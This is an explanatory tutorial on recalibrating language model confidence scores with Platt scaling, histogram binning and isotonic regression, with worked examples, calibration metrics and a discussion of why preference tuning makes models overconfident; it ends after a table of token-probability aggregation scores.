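# Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression applied to language model confidence

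## What is being recalibrated, and why do tuned models need it?

A language model can give its confidence in an answer as a number for how likely the answer is to be correct. In many of the models people use, this number is too high. Recalibration corrects it after training, without changing the model. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression are three classical statistical methods for doing this. Each uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a function that converts the raw confidence into a more realistic probability.

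Suppose a model answers 200 questions, states 95% confidence in each answer, and gets 140 right. A user who trusts the stated confidence expects about 10 errors but finds 60, because the model's accuracy is only 70%. Recent systems are also overconfident, though by less. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by frontier models, groups answers by stated confidence. In one test condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its mean confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were correct.

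A confidence score is *calibrated* if, of the answers given confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Writing $C$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), the condition is $\Pr(Y=1 \mid C=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that calibration is a property of a model and a set of questions together. For example, a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly miscalibrated on mathematics.

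A *calibration map* is a function $f$, fitted after training, that converts a raw score $s$ into a probability of correctness. It is fitted on a *calibration set* of pairs $(s_i, y_i)$, where $s_i$ is the score for an answer and $y_i$ records whether that answer was correct. In the example above, the map only needs to satisfy $f(0.95)=0.70$. It changes the confidence but not the answer, so the model still gets 140 questions right. *Temperature scaling*, a common point of comparison, is a map with a single parameter $T$. It divides the logits (the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities), or the log-odds of one confidence score, by $T$. With $T$ at about 3.5, a confidence of 95% becomes 70% and one of 99% becomes 79%.

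### Two kinds of raw score

A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token as it goes. *Sequence likelihood* is a confidence score computed from those probabilities. For an answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_L$, the two usual versions are the product and the geometric mean:

$$s_{\text{prod}}=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_i, \qquad s_{\text{geo}}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_i\Big)^{1/L}.$$

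If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.68 and their geometric mean is 0.88. The product is the probability of that exact string, and it shrinks with length, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each come to 0.36. The geometric mean removes most of that effect, but it is no longer the probability of anything. Neither measure accounts for paraphrase. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and the model splits its probability among them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter.

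*Stated confidence*, which papers call verbalized confidence, is a number, usually a percentage, that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It requires only the model's text output, whereas sequence likelihood requires token probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) used stated confidence in *ConfidenceBench* to compare 15 models from three companies, asking each model for a letter and a number from 0 to 100.

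Both scores can vary for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels constant across five open models and four datasets, and changed only the context in which they read the token probabilities. This shifted the calibration gap between the two scores by about as much as the gap itself, and in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations it reversed which score was better calibrated. A recalibration map fitted on scores from one prompt therefore strictly applies only to that prompt.

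### Measuring the error

The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Its value depends on how many bins the analyst picks (ten of equal width is a frequent choice). Two other measures need no bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, they are

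$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln c_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big].$$

The Brier score and log loss are both *proper scoring rules*, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability. If an answer is correct with probability $q$, the expected Brier penalty for confidence $c$ is $q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $c=q$. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite. Models do write "100%", so anyone computing log loss on stated confidence has to cap the values first.

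*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average.

The 200 answers from the opening example show why one measure is not enough. The first row below has the raw scores. The second row has the scores after a map replaced each one with the average accuracy. The third row has a hypothetical score that separates the answers into a safer half and a riskier half.

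| Confidence in 200 answers, 140 correct | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.935 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 100 answers (90 correct), 50% on the other 100 (50 correct) | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 | 0.74 |

The map in the second row achieves a perfect ECE but doesn't show a user which sixty answers to distrust. The Brier score and log loss do distinguish the last two rows, because they reward confidence that varies with correctness. The same problem occurs in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated stated confidence. Its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not improve, because the model had mostly moved its answers among a few confidence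 values it used often.

A strictly increasing calibration map does not change AUROC. No calibration map can separate two answers with the same raw score, and this matters a good deal for models that state only a few round percentages.

### Why preference tuning disturbs confidence

A *base model*, which has not yet been tuned, is trained only to predict the next token, by minimising log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues use this fact to explain calibration in base models. If a base model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on 60% of them, moving a little probability away from its favoured answers on those questions would lower the loss. A training process that picks up easy improvements should already have made this one. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such re-weighting would lower the loss. They assume that real pre-training reaches this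 point, and support the assumption with partial proofs and a large set of experiments.

Preference tuning trains a model on human or model judgements of which answers are better. The two standard methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Neither objective requires probabilities to match frequencies. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer A has a 70% chance of being correct and answer B has a 30% chance, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A model that produces A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ on average, while one that always produces A earns 0.70. Training with log loss would have kept the model at 70%. The reward pushes it towards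 certainty, although in practice developers limit this by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Reward models can also raise stated confidence. Leng and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), found that reward models often favour high-confidence responses whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who tunes for benchmark accuracy ends up rewarding guesses.

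### What the measurements show

In 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* described the pre-trained GPT-4 as highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and reported that calibration got worse after post-training (the tuning that follows pre-training). The same year, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their own probabilities. Closed models gave no access to token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues roughly estimated the models' probabilities by sampling ten answers per question and using the share that agreed. For GPT-4, the expected calibration error (ECE) was lower with stated confidence than with these estimates, at 0.024 against 0.078 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.350 against 0.445 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.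 Claude 1 did worse with stated confidence on science questions (0.265 against 0.216).

An ECE of 0.350 is still poor, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.156. The stated numbers were an improvement that itself needed recalibrating.

In a more recent comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE on MMLU for the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, once from the probabilities of the answer letters and once from the percentages the models stated. The tuned versions here ran in their normal chat format.

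| Model | Token probabilities, base | Token probabilities, tuned | Stated confidence, base | Stated confidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

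Tuning raised the calibration error for every model and both scores, even as accuracy went up. For token probabilities, the average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, mostly because of the tuning itself rather than the chat format. For stated confidence, the experimenters asked about all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, so a model that gives every option a high percentage gets a very large ECE. A user who asks only about the model's chosen answer would probably see a smaller gap. But small tuned models can do badly on that simpler test too. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs of 0.492 and 0.570 for the stated confidence of two 3-billion-parameter models in their own answers to factual questions.

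Instruction tuning usually mixes supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) with preference tuning, so the table cannot separate their effects. Nakkiran and colleagues separated them by comparing three models from one lineage: a Mistral 7B base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with DPO on top. They estimated confidence by sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same ordering for Qwen3-4B when supervised fine-tuning and DPO use identical data. But its rejected answers were random wrong labels or empty strings, which are very different from human preference data, so the experiment is better evidence about the DPO objective than about how companies tune their products.

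Tuned models are also not always overconfident. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of ConfidenceBench, Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best models, was underconfident on all four types of question. A calibration map must therefore be able to raise confidence as well as lower it, and each model needs its own map.

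### Who marks the answers

Fitting any of these maps requires outcomes $y_i$, so a person or a program must decide whether each answer in the calibration set is correct. This step takes most of the effort in all the methods. A computer can fit a curve to a few thousand pairs of numbers very quickly, but experts may need weeks to mark a few thousand answers if no answer key exists.

A program can mark multiple-choice and numerical answers, but free text is harder to mark. Tian and colleagues found that exact matching would reject too many correct answers with different wording, so they used a GPT model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. For TriviaQA, they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because GPT-3.5's judgments differed too often from a human evaluator's. Refusals also need a rule. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random choice at 25%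 confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that decline the hardest questions.

Grading errors carry over into the calibration map. If 70% of answers are correct and the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, 63% of answers will be marked correct in the calibration set, and a well-fitted map will return 63%. An ECE computed from the same grader's marks would still look excellent.

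## How does each of the three maps work?

Machine-learning researchers introduced all three maps to calibrate two-class classifiers, which score how likely an example is to belong to one class rather than the other. For a language model, the two classes are "this answer is correct" and "this answer is wrong", and the score is the raw confidence. The maps differ mainly in what they assume about the relation between score and accuracy. Platt scaling assumes a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and histogram binning doesn't make even that assumption.

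One small calibration set is enough to show all three at work. A model answers 100 questions and states only four different confidences:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

The mean confidence is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.64, so the model is overconfident by 29 points. The answers at 80% confidence were also more accurate than those at 90%. This may well be chance, because the two groups would have had the same accuracy if five of the ten answers at 80% had been correct instead of six. Each map handles this reversal differently.

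### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) worked with support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. Such a machine gives each example a score $f$ that can be any number: the sign shows which side of the boundary the example is on, and the size reflects how far away it is. Platt trained the machine first and then fitted a curve that turns its scores into probabilities. In the notation of Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, the curve is

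$$\Pr(y=1 \mid f)\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp(Af+B)}.$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. The log-odds of the probability are $-(Af+B)$, so the method assumes that they are a straight-line function of the score.

A language model's confidence already lies between 0 and 1. The usual adaptation, which came later than Platt's paper, first converts the confidence to log-odds and then applies the straight line there. With $\operatorname{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ and $\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$, the map is

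$$g(s)=\sigma\big(a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(s)+b\big).$$

The logit step has two advantages over putting $s$ straight into a sigmoid. With $a=1$ and $b=0$ the map returns the original confidence, so it can leave calibrated confidences unchanged, which a sigmoid of $s$ cannot do at any setting. The logit step also allows a more suitable curve. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that naive Bayes classifiers push probabilities towards 0 and 1 because they wrongly treat related features as independent. Overconfident language models have a similar fault. Correcting this requires a curve that is steep near the ends and flatter in the middle. The function $g$ has that shape when $a$ is between 0 and 1, but a sigmoid of $s$ never does.

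To fit the map, a computer searches for the $a$ and $b$ that give the smallest log loss on the calibration set:

$$L(a,b)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln g(s_i)+(1-y_i)\ln(1-g(s_i))\big].$$

At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives two conditions:

$$\sum_i\big(g(s_i)-y_i\big)=0,\qquad \sum_i\operatorname{logit}(s_i)\big(g(s_i)-y_i\big)=0.$$

The left condition means that the average output equals the accuracy on the calibration set, so Platt scaling always corrects the overall level of confidence on those answers. The right condition means that the remaining errors have no straight-line trend in the log-odds. The outputs can still be wrong at particular confidences if the true relation is not a straight line.

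For the 100 answers, with 100% replaced by 99% for a reason explained below, the fit gives $a\approx0.355$ and $b\approx-0.433$. The map turns 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% into 0.51, 0.59, 0.65 and 0.77. Their average over the 100 answers is 0.64, as it must be. No output matches the accuracy of its group, because two parameters cannot fit four accuracies. The map also does not reproduce the irregularity, and assigns higher confidence to the answers at 90% than to those at 80%.

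In terms of odds, the map raises the original odds to the power of the slope $a$ and multiplies the result by $e^b$, where $b$ is the intercept. For example, a confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Raising 19 to the power 0.355 gives 2.84, and multiplying by $e^{-0.433}=0.65$ gives odds of 1.84 to 1, which is a probability of 0.65. A slope below 1 pulls confidences towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes them away from it. The intercept moves every confidence in the same direction. In a tutorial on calibration, Flach also distinguishes between classifiers whose probabilities need to move towards or away from the centre and those whose probabilities all need to rise or all need to fall.

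Temperature scaling of a single confidence is Platt scaling with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$. It cannot turn a confidence above 50% into one below 50%, however large $T$ is. Platt scaling can, which is necessary for some models because their accuracy may be only 40% when their stated confidence is 80%.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) fitted these maps to Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each. On questions with twelve options, Laya's mean confidence was 94.7% and its accuracy was 72.2%. Platt scaling gave a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of -0.45. These values change a confidence of 99.9% to about 78% and one of 90% to about 52%.

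Lin and colleagues proved that the loss is convex, so any minimum a computer finds is the lowest one. The solution is also unique unless all the scores are equal. If a model states 95% every time, for example, the data determine only the number $a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(0.95)+b$, and many pairs of $a$ and $b$ fit equally well. Lin and colleagues found the minimum with Newton's method, which approximates the loss near the current $a$ and $b$ by a quadratic and moves to the minimum of that quadratic. If the loss doesn't fall enough, their algorithm keeps halving the step until it does.

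The arithmetic needs care when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Platt's published pseudocode computed $1-p$ directly, and for $p$ very near 1 a computer can round this to zero, whose logarithm is infinite. Lin and colleagues rewrote the loss to avoid that subtraction. They compared their program with Platt's on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On one dataset, both programs worked equally well. On the other, Platt's program averaged 589 overflow errors (numbers too large for the computer to store) per problem, while the new version had none and reached a slightly lower loss.

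### Softened targets

Platt also changed the outcomes that the curve is fitted to. Instead of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, he used

$$t_+=\frac{N_++1}{N_++2},\qquad t_-=\frac{1}{N_-+2},$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. According to *Probability Calibration Trees*, the formulas follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. The reasoning starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $N_+$ cases that all turned out correct, the expected probability for the next one is $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$, which is a little less than 1.

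The example has 64 correct and 36 wrong answers, so the targets are $65/66\approx0.985$ and $1/38\approx0.026$. The slope falls from 0.355 to about 0.34 and the intercept rises to about -0.39, but no output changes by more than 0.01. The effect is much larger in tiny calibration sets. With four correct answers and one wrong answer, the targets are 0.83 and 0.33.

Softening the targets also keeps the fitted slope finite when every correct answer in the calibration set has a higher score than every wrong one. With targets of 0 and 1, a steeper curve would then always have a lower log loss, so the best slope would be infinite. With softened targets, the loss rises again once the outputs go beyond the targets, so a finite minimum exists. Khan and Misri kept the targets at 0 and 1 but guarded against extreme slopes with a small penalty for moving away from $a=1$, $b=0$ and a limit on the size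 of each Newton step. When they tried a plain Newton iteration, the slope for one group of questions reached almost 80,000 in magnitude, and the ECE on held-out answers, averaged over the groups, was 0.139 instead of 0.078.

### Confidences of 0% and 100%

The logit of 1 is infinite and the logit of 0 is minus infinity. With any positive slope, Platt scaling would therefore leave a confidence of 100% unchanged, and the five wrong answers at 100% in the example would make the log loss infinite. To avoid this, whoever fits the map has to *clip* the scores first, replacing any score beyond a limit with that limit. Khan and Misri clip at 0.01% and 99.99%.

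The limit looks like a technical detail, but it changes the fit. Here are three versions of the map for the same 100 answers:

| | Clipped at 99% | Clipped at 99.9% | Clipped at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope $a$ | 0.355 | 0.173 | 0.110 |
| Intercept $b$ | -0.433 | 0.010 | 0.170 |
| Output for 80% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Output for 90% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Output for 95% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
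| Output for 99% (not in the calibration set) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Output for 100% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Moving the limit from 99% to 99.9% changes the logit of the top group from 4.6 to 6.9. The twenty answers in that group now lie much further to the right, so the fitted line has to be flatter to reach them. The slope halves and the intercept moves close to zero. The accuracy of those twenty answers determines the output for 100% in each case, so that output hardly changes. The other outputs shift, most of all at a confidence of 99%, which the model never stated in the calibration set. Depending on the limit, a later answer at 99% gets a probability of 0.77, 0.69 or 0.66.

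The calibration set is not enough to determine which limit is right. The log loss per answer is 0.641, 0.643 and 0.644 for the three versions, and differences that small mean little with 100 answers. The limit works like a third parameter that someone chooses by hand. It has to stay the same when the map is in use, and a reported slope is hard to interpret without it.

Khan and Misri ran into a similar problem with temperature scaling. They recorded Laya's probabilities to only four decimal places, so many unlikely options were recorded as exactly zero. They had to replace these zeros with a small positive number before taking logarithms. For the twelve-option questions, the fitted temperature was 4.20 when that number was one in a billion, 2.84 when it was one in a million and 2.25 when it was 0.00005. But the calibration error on held-out answers, averaged over question types, hardly changed.

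Clipping also caps the confidence the map can produce. With Khan and Misri's slope and intercept for the twelve-option questions, and their clipping limit of 99.99%, no answer can get a confidence above about 86%.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of calibration-set answers that had similar confidence. Zadrozny and Elkan introduced it in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (2001). They studied a charity that had to decide which past donors to ask for another gift. Each request cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeded that amount. If a donor's gift was expected to be $13.60, the probability had to be above 5%. Ranking donors by how likely they were to give would not have been enough, because the decision depended on the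 probability itself.

A naive Bayes classifier ranked the donors reasonably well, but its probabilities were too extreme. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the 95,412 people in the training data by score and divided them into ten bins of equal size. For a new person, they found the bin that contained the person's score and used the fraction of donors in it as the probability. In the notation used here, if $B(s)$ is the set of calibration answers in the same bin as the score $s$, the map is

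$$h(s)=\frac{1}{|B(s)|}\sum_{i\in B(s)}y_i.$$

Zadrozny and Elkan reused the classifier's training data to fit the bins, because they considered separate data unnecessary for naive Bayes. For most other methods, they recommended separate data to avoid overfitting. This recommendation applies to language models too, because a model may have memorised questions from its training data and would then look more accurate on those questions than on new ones.

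There are two common ways to place the boundaries. *Equal-width* bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. *Equal-mass* bins each contain the same number of calibration answers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) calls these uniform-mass bins. Zadrozny and Elkan used equal-mass bins.

The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins matters for overconfident models, because most of their scores are near the top. Of Laya's 270 answers to twelve-option questions, 240 had a confidence above 80%. Five equal-width bins would put those 240 answers in one bin, giving them all the same output, and leave 30 for the other four bins. Equal-mass bins would contain 54 answers each and could separate a confidence of 90% from one of 99.9%. But an equal-mass bin can be very wide where scores are rare, so answers at 30% and 70% might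 get the same output.

In the 100-answer example, the natural choice is one bin for each stated value. The map then turns 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% into 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75, which are the accuracies in the first table. With ten equal-width bins that each include their upper boundary, 95% and 100% fall into the same bin, and both become $43/60\approx0.72$. Exact equal-mass bins are impossible here, because four bins of 25 would split the thirty answers at 90% between two bins.

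With more bins, each covers a narrower range of scores but holds fewer answers, so its measured accuracy is less reliable. Khan and Misri use up to eight bins and reduce the number when the calibration set is small, aiming for at least ten answers per bin.

Histogram binning can also smooth the accuracy of a small bin. If a bin contains three answers and all are correct, plain histogram binning returns 100%, and a single later mistake in that bin makes the log loss infinite. The *Laplace correction* replaces $k$ correct out of $n$ with $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which gives 80% here. Platt's softened targets use the same formula, applied once to all the correct answers and once to all the wrong ones.

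Decision trees also estimate probabilities from small groups of examples, and Zadrozny and Elkan discussed how to smooth those estimates. They objected that the Laplace correction pulls every estimate towards 50%, even when the overall rate is far from 50%, as it was for their donors. They preferred $(k+bm)/(n+m)$, where $b$ is the overall rate (not Platt's intercept) and $m$ controls how strong the pull is. They suggested choosing $m$ so that $bm$ is about 10. In the example, where overall accuracy is 0.64, this formula changes the output for the bin at 80% from 0.60 to 0.625.

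### Isotonic regression

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed isotonic regression for calibration in a second paper, in 2002. Like histogram binning, it averages outcomes over groups of answers with similar scores. But the data determine the groups, and the output can never fall as the score rises. Among all functions with that property, the method picks the one with the smallest squared error:

$$\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(s_i)-y_i\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(s)\le f(t)\text{ whenever }s<t.$$

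Isotonic regression's restriction to non-decreasing maps makes sense only if the raw score ranks answers roughly correctly, an assumption that *Getting More Out of Small Data Sets* attributes to the 2002 paper. If a model were more often right when it stated a lower confidence, isotonic regression would produce a flat map instead of a decreasing one.

The standard way to find the solution is the *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm:

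1. Sort the calibration answers by score. Put answers with the same score into one block and record the block's accuracy.
2. Compare neighbouring blocks from left to right. If a block has a higher accuracy than the next one, merge the two and compute the accuracy of the merged block.
3. After a merge, compare the new block with the one to its left, and merge again if the order is still wrong.
4. Stop when the accuracies never decrease from left to right.

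Isotonic regression starts with the 100 answers in four blocks, with accuracies of 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75. The second accuracy is lower than the first, so the algorithm merges those two blocks into one with 21 of 40 answers correct, an accuracy of 0.525. The accuracies now increase from block to block, so the merging stops. The map turns confidences of 80% and 90% into 0.525, 95% into 0.70 and 100% into 0.75.

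Merging groups that violate the ordering minimises the squared error under the restriction. Without the restriction, the best outputs for the 80% and 90% groups would be 0.60 and 0.50. Since the output for 80% may not be higher than the output for 90%, the best allowed choice is to make them equal. The common value $v$ that minimises $10(v-0.60)^2+30(v-0.50)^2$ is 0.525, the accuracy of the two groups combined.

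After each merge, the algorithm has to compare the new block with the one before it, because the merge may have lowered the accuracy below that of the earlier block. Suppose six answers with no tied scores, in order of rising confidence, have outcomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The third answer is correct and the fourth is wrong, so they merge into a block with an accuracy of 1/2. The second answer's accuracy of 1 is now higher than the block's, so it joins the block and raises the accuracy to 2/3. The fifth answer is wrong, so it joins too and lowers the accuracy to 1/2. The result is 0 for the lowest score, 1/2 for the middle four and 1 for the highest.

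The solution to isotonic regression is always a step function. When a group of answers shares one output, and the outputs just below and above it are different, the shared output can change slightly without breaking the ordering. No such change can reduce the squared error at the minimum, so the shared output must equal the group's average outcome. An answer that shares its output with no other must therefore have an output of exactly 0 or 1, because its outcome is 0 or 1. Any output between 0 and 1 is shared by a group of answers, and the function is flat across that group.

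In the six-answer example, isotonic regression mapped the single answer at the bottom of the range to 0 and the single answer at the top to 1. This is a weakness, because the map can output 1 just because one answer at the top happens to be correct. Khan and Misri point out that their histogram code guards against bins with very few answers, but their isotonic regression has no such protection.

The algorithm determines outputs only for scores that occur in the calibration set, so the programmer has to choose a rule for the scores in between. Suppose the model in the 100-answer example later states 92%. Khan and Misri's isotonic code uses the next block up and returns 0.70, while drawing a straight line between the outputs at 90% and 95% gives 0.595. Their histogram code, fitted on the same calibration set, puts the answer in the bin that begins at 90% and returns 0.50. The two step maps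 differ by 20 points on this answer because they fill the gaps differently. Platt scaling needs no such rule because it fits a smooth curve, which gives 0.61.

### What the maps do to the ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the proof that a strictly increasing map $g$ leaves it unchanged takes two lines:

$$s_i>s_j\iff g(s_i)>g(s_j),\qquad s_i=s_j\iff g(s_i)=g(s_j),$$

so every pair of one correct and one wrong answer still counts as 1, ½ or 0, exactly as it did before.

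Platt scaling is strictly increasing when the slope is positive, except for ties created by clipping. If confidence is clipped at 99%, for example, answers at 99.2% and 99.8% get the same output. The slope can be negative if higher-confidence answers in the calibration set were correct less often, in which case the map reverses the ranking.

Histogram binning and isotonic regression can change AUROC. Both give the same output to all scores within a bin or block, which creates ties. A tie between a correct and a wrong answer lowers AUROC if the correct answer originally had the higher score. Histogram binning can also reverse the order, as in the example, where 80% becomes 0.60 and 90% becomes 0.50. A user who accepts only answers above 0.55 would then accept the answers at 80% and reject those at 90%.

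The results for the 100 answers, measured on the same answers that the maps were fitted on, are:

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.290 | 0.310 | 0.602 |
| Platt scaling, clipped at 99% | 0.059 | 0.225 | 0.602 |
| Histogram binning, one bin per value | 0 | 0.221 | 0.615 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.221 | 0.609 |

The ECE in this table uses a separate bin for each distinct output. Histogram binning and isotonic regression have an ECE of zero because each output is the accuracy of a group of answers in the calibration set. Their ECE would be zero even if the labels were random. Khan and Misri found the same pattern when they scored the maps on the answers used for fitting. The ECE averaged over question types was 0.000 for both step maps and 0.035 for Platt scaling. A fair comparison needs answers that were not used for fitting.

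The step maps have a higher AUROC for the same reason. Histogram binning reordered the groups to match their accuracies in this set, even at 80%, where the difference was one answer. That reordering could just as easily lower AUROC on new answers.

Isotonic regression also has a geometric explanation. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as a user lowers the threshold for accepting answers. In the example, the answers at 100% add 3 correct answers for each wrong one, those at 95% add 2.3, those at 90% add 1, and those at 80% add 1.5. The rise from 1 to 1.5 makes a dent in the curve. Isotonic regression merges the last two groups, which replaces the dent with a straight line. *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) shows that, in general, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm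 is equivalent to drawing the smallest outline without dents around the ROC curve. On the calibration set, isotonic regression can therefore raise AUROC but never lower it.

### Beta calibration and scaling-binning

Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, proposed a curve with three parameters, $\operatorname{logit} g(s)=\alpha\ln s-\beta\ln(1-s)+\gamma$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at least zero. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the scores of correct answers and those of wrong answers each have a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The curve is Platt scaling with the logit step when $\alpha=\beta$, but it can correct high confidences more strongly than low ones when they differ. This extra flexibility is useful only if the scores are spread out. In the 100-answer example, every score is at least 80%, so $\ln s$ varies only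 between -0.22 and about 0, and the data barely constrain $\alpha$.

*Scaling-binning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, combines a smooth curve with bins. It splits the calibration set into three parts, using the first to fit a curve such as Platt's, the second to choose equal-mass bins of the curve's outputs, and the third to average the curve's outputs within each bin. Histogram binning averages the outcomes instead. Outcomes are all 0 or 1, while the curve's outputs within a bin are close together, so the average of the outputs is much less noisy and scaling-binning needs fewer marked answers. If the Platt outputs for the two lower confidences in the example shared a bin, scaling-binning would return 0.57 and histogram binning would return 0.525 (ignoring the three-way split). The bins also make the remaining error measurable, because with a smooth curve, overestimates and underestimates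 inside one measuring bin can cancel out. For an image classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling, Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

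## How are the maps applied to the probabilities of generated text?

For a multiple-choice question, the raw score can be the probability of a single letter. Sentences and program code have many tokens, each with its own probability, so fitting a map requires first combining these probabilities into one score. The method of combining them largely determines how the answers are ranked, and neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can do much to correct a ranking with many wrong answers above correct ones.

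### From many probabilities to one score

Here are three invented answers with their token probabilities. The first correctly names the Peace of Westphalia in a ten-token sentence, with eight tokens at 0.97 and the others at 0.80 and 0.75. The second wrongly gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, in two tokens at 0.62 and 0.98. The third is a 30-token piece of code that fails because of one wrong comparison sign, which had a probability of 0.35. The other tokens were all at 0.99.

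| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westphalia (10 tokens, correct) | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Sydney (2 tokens, wrong) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Code (30 tokens, wrong) | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

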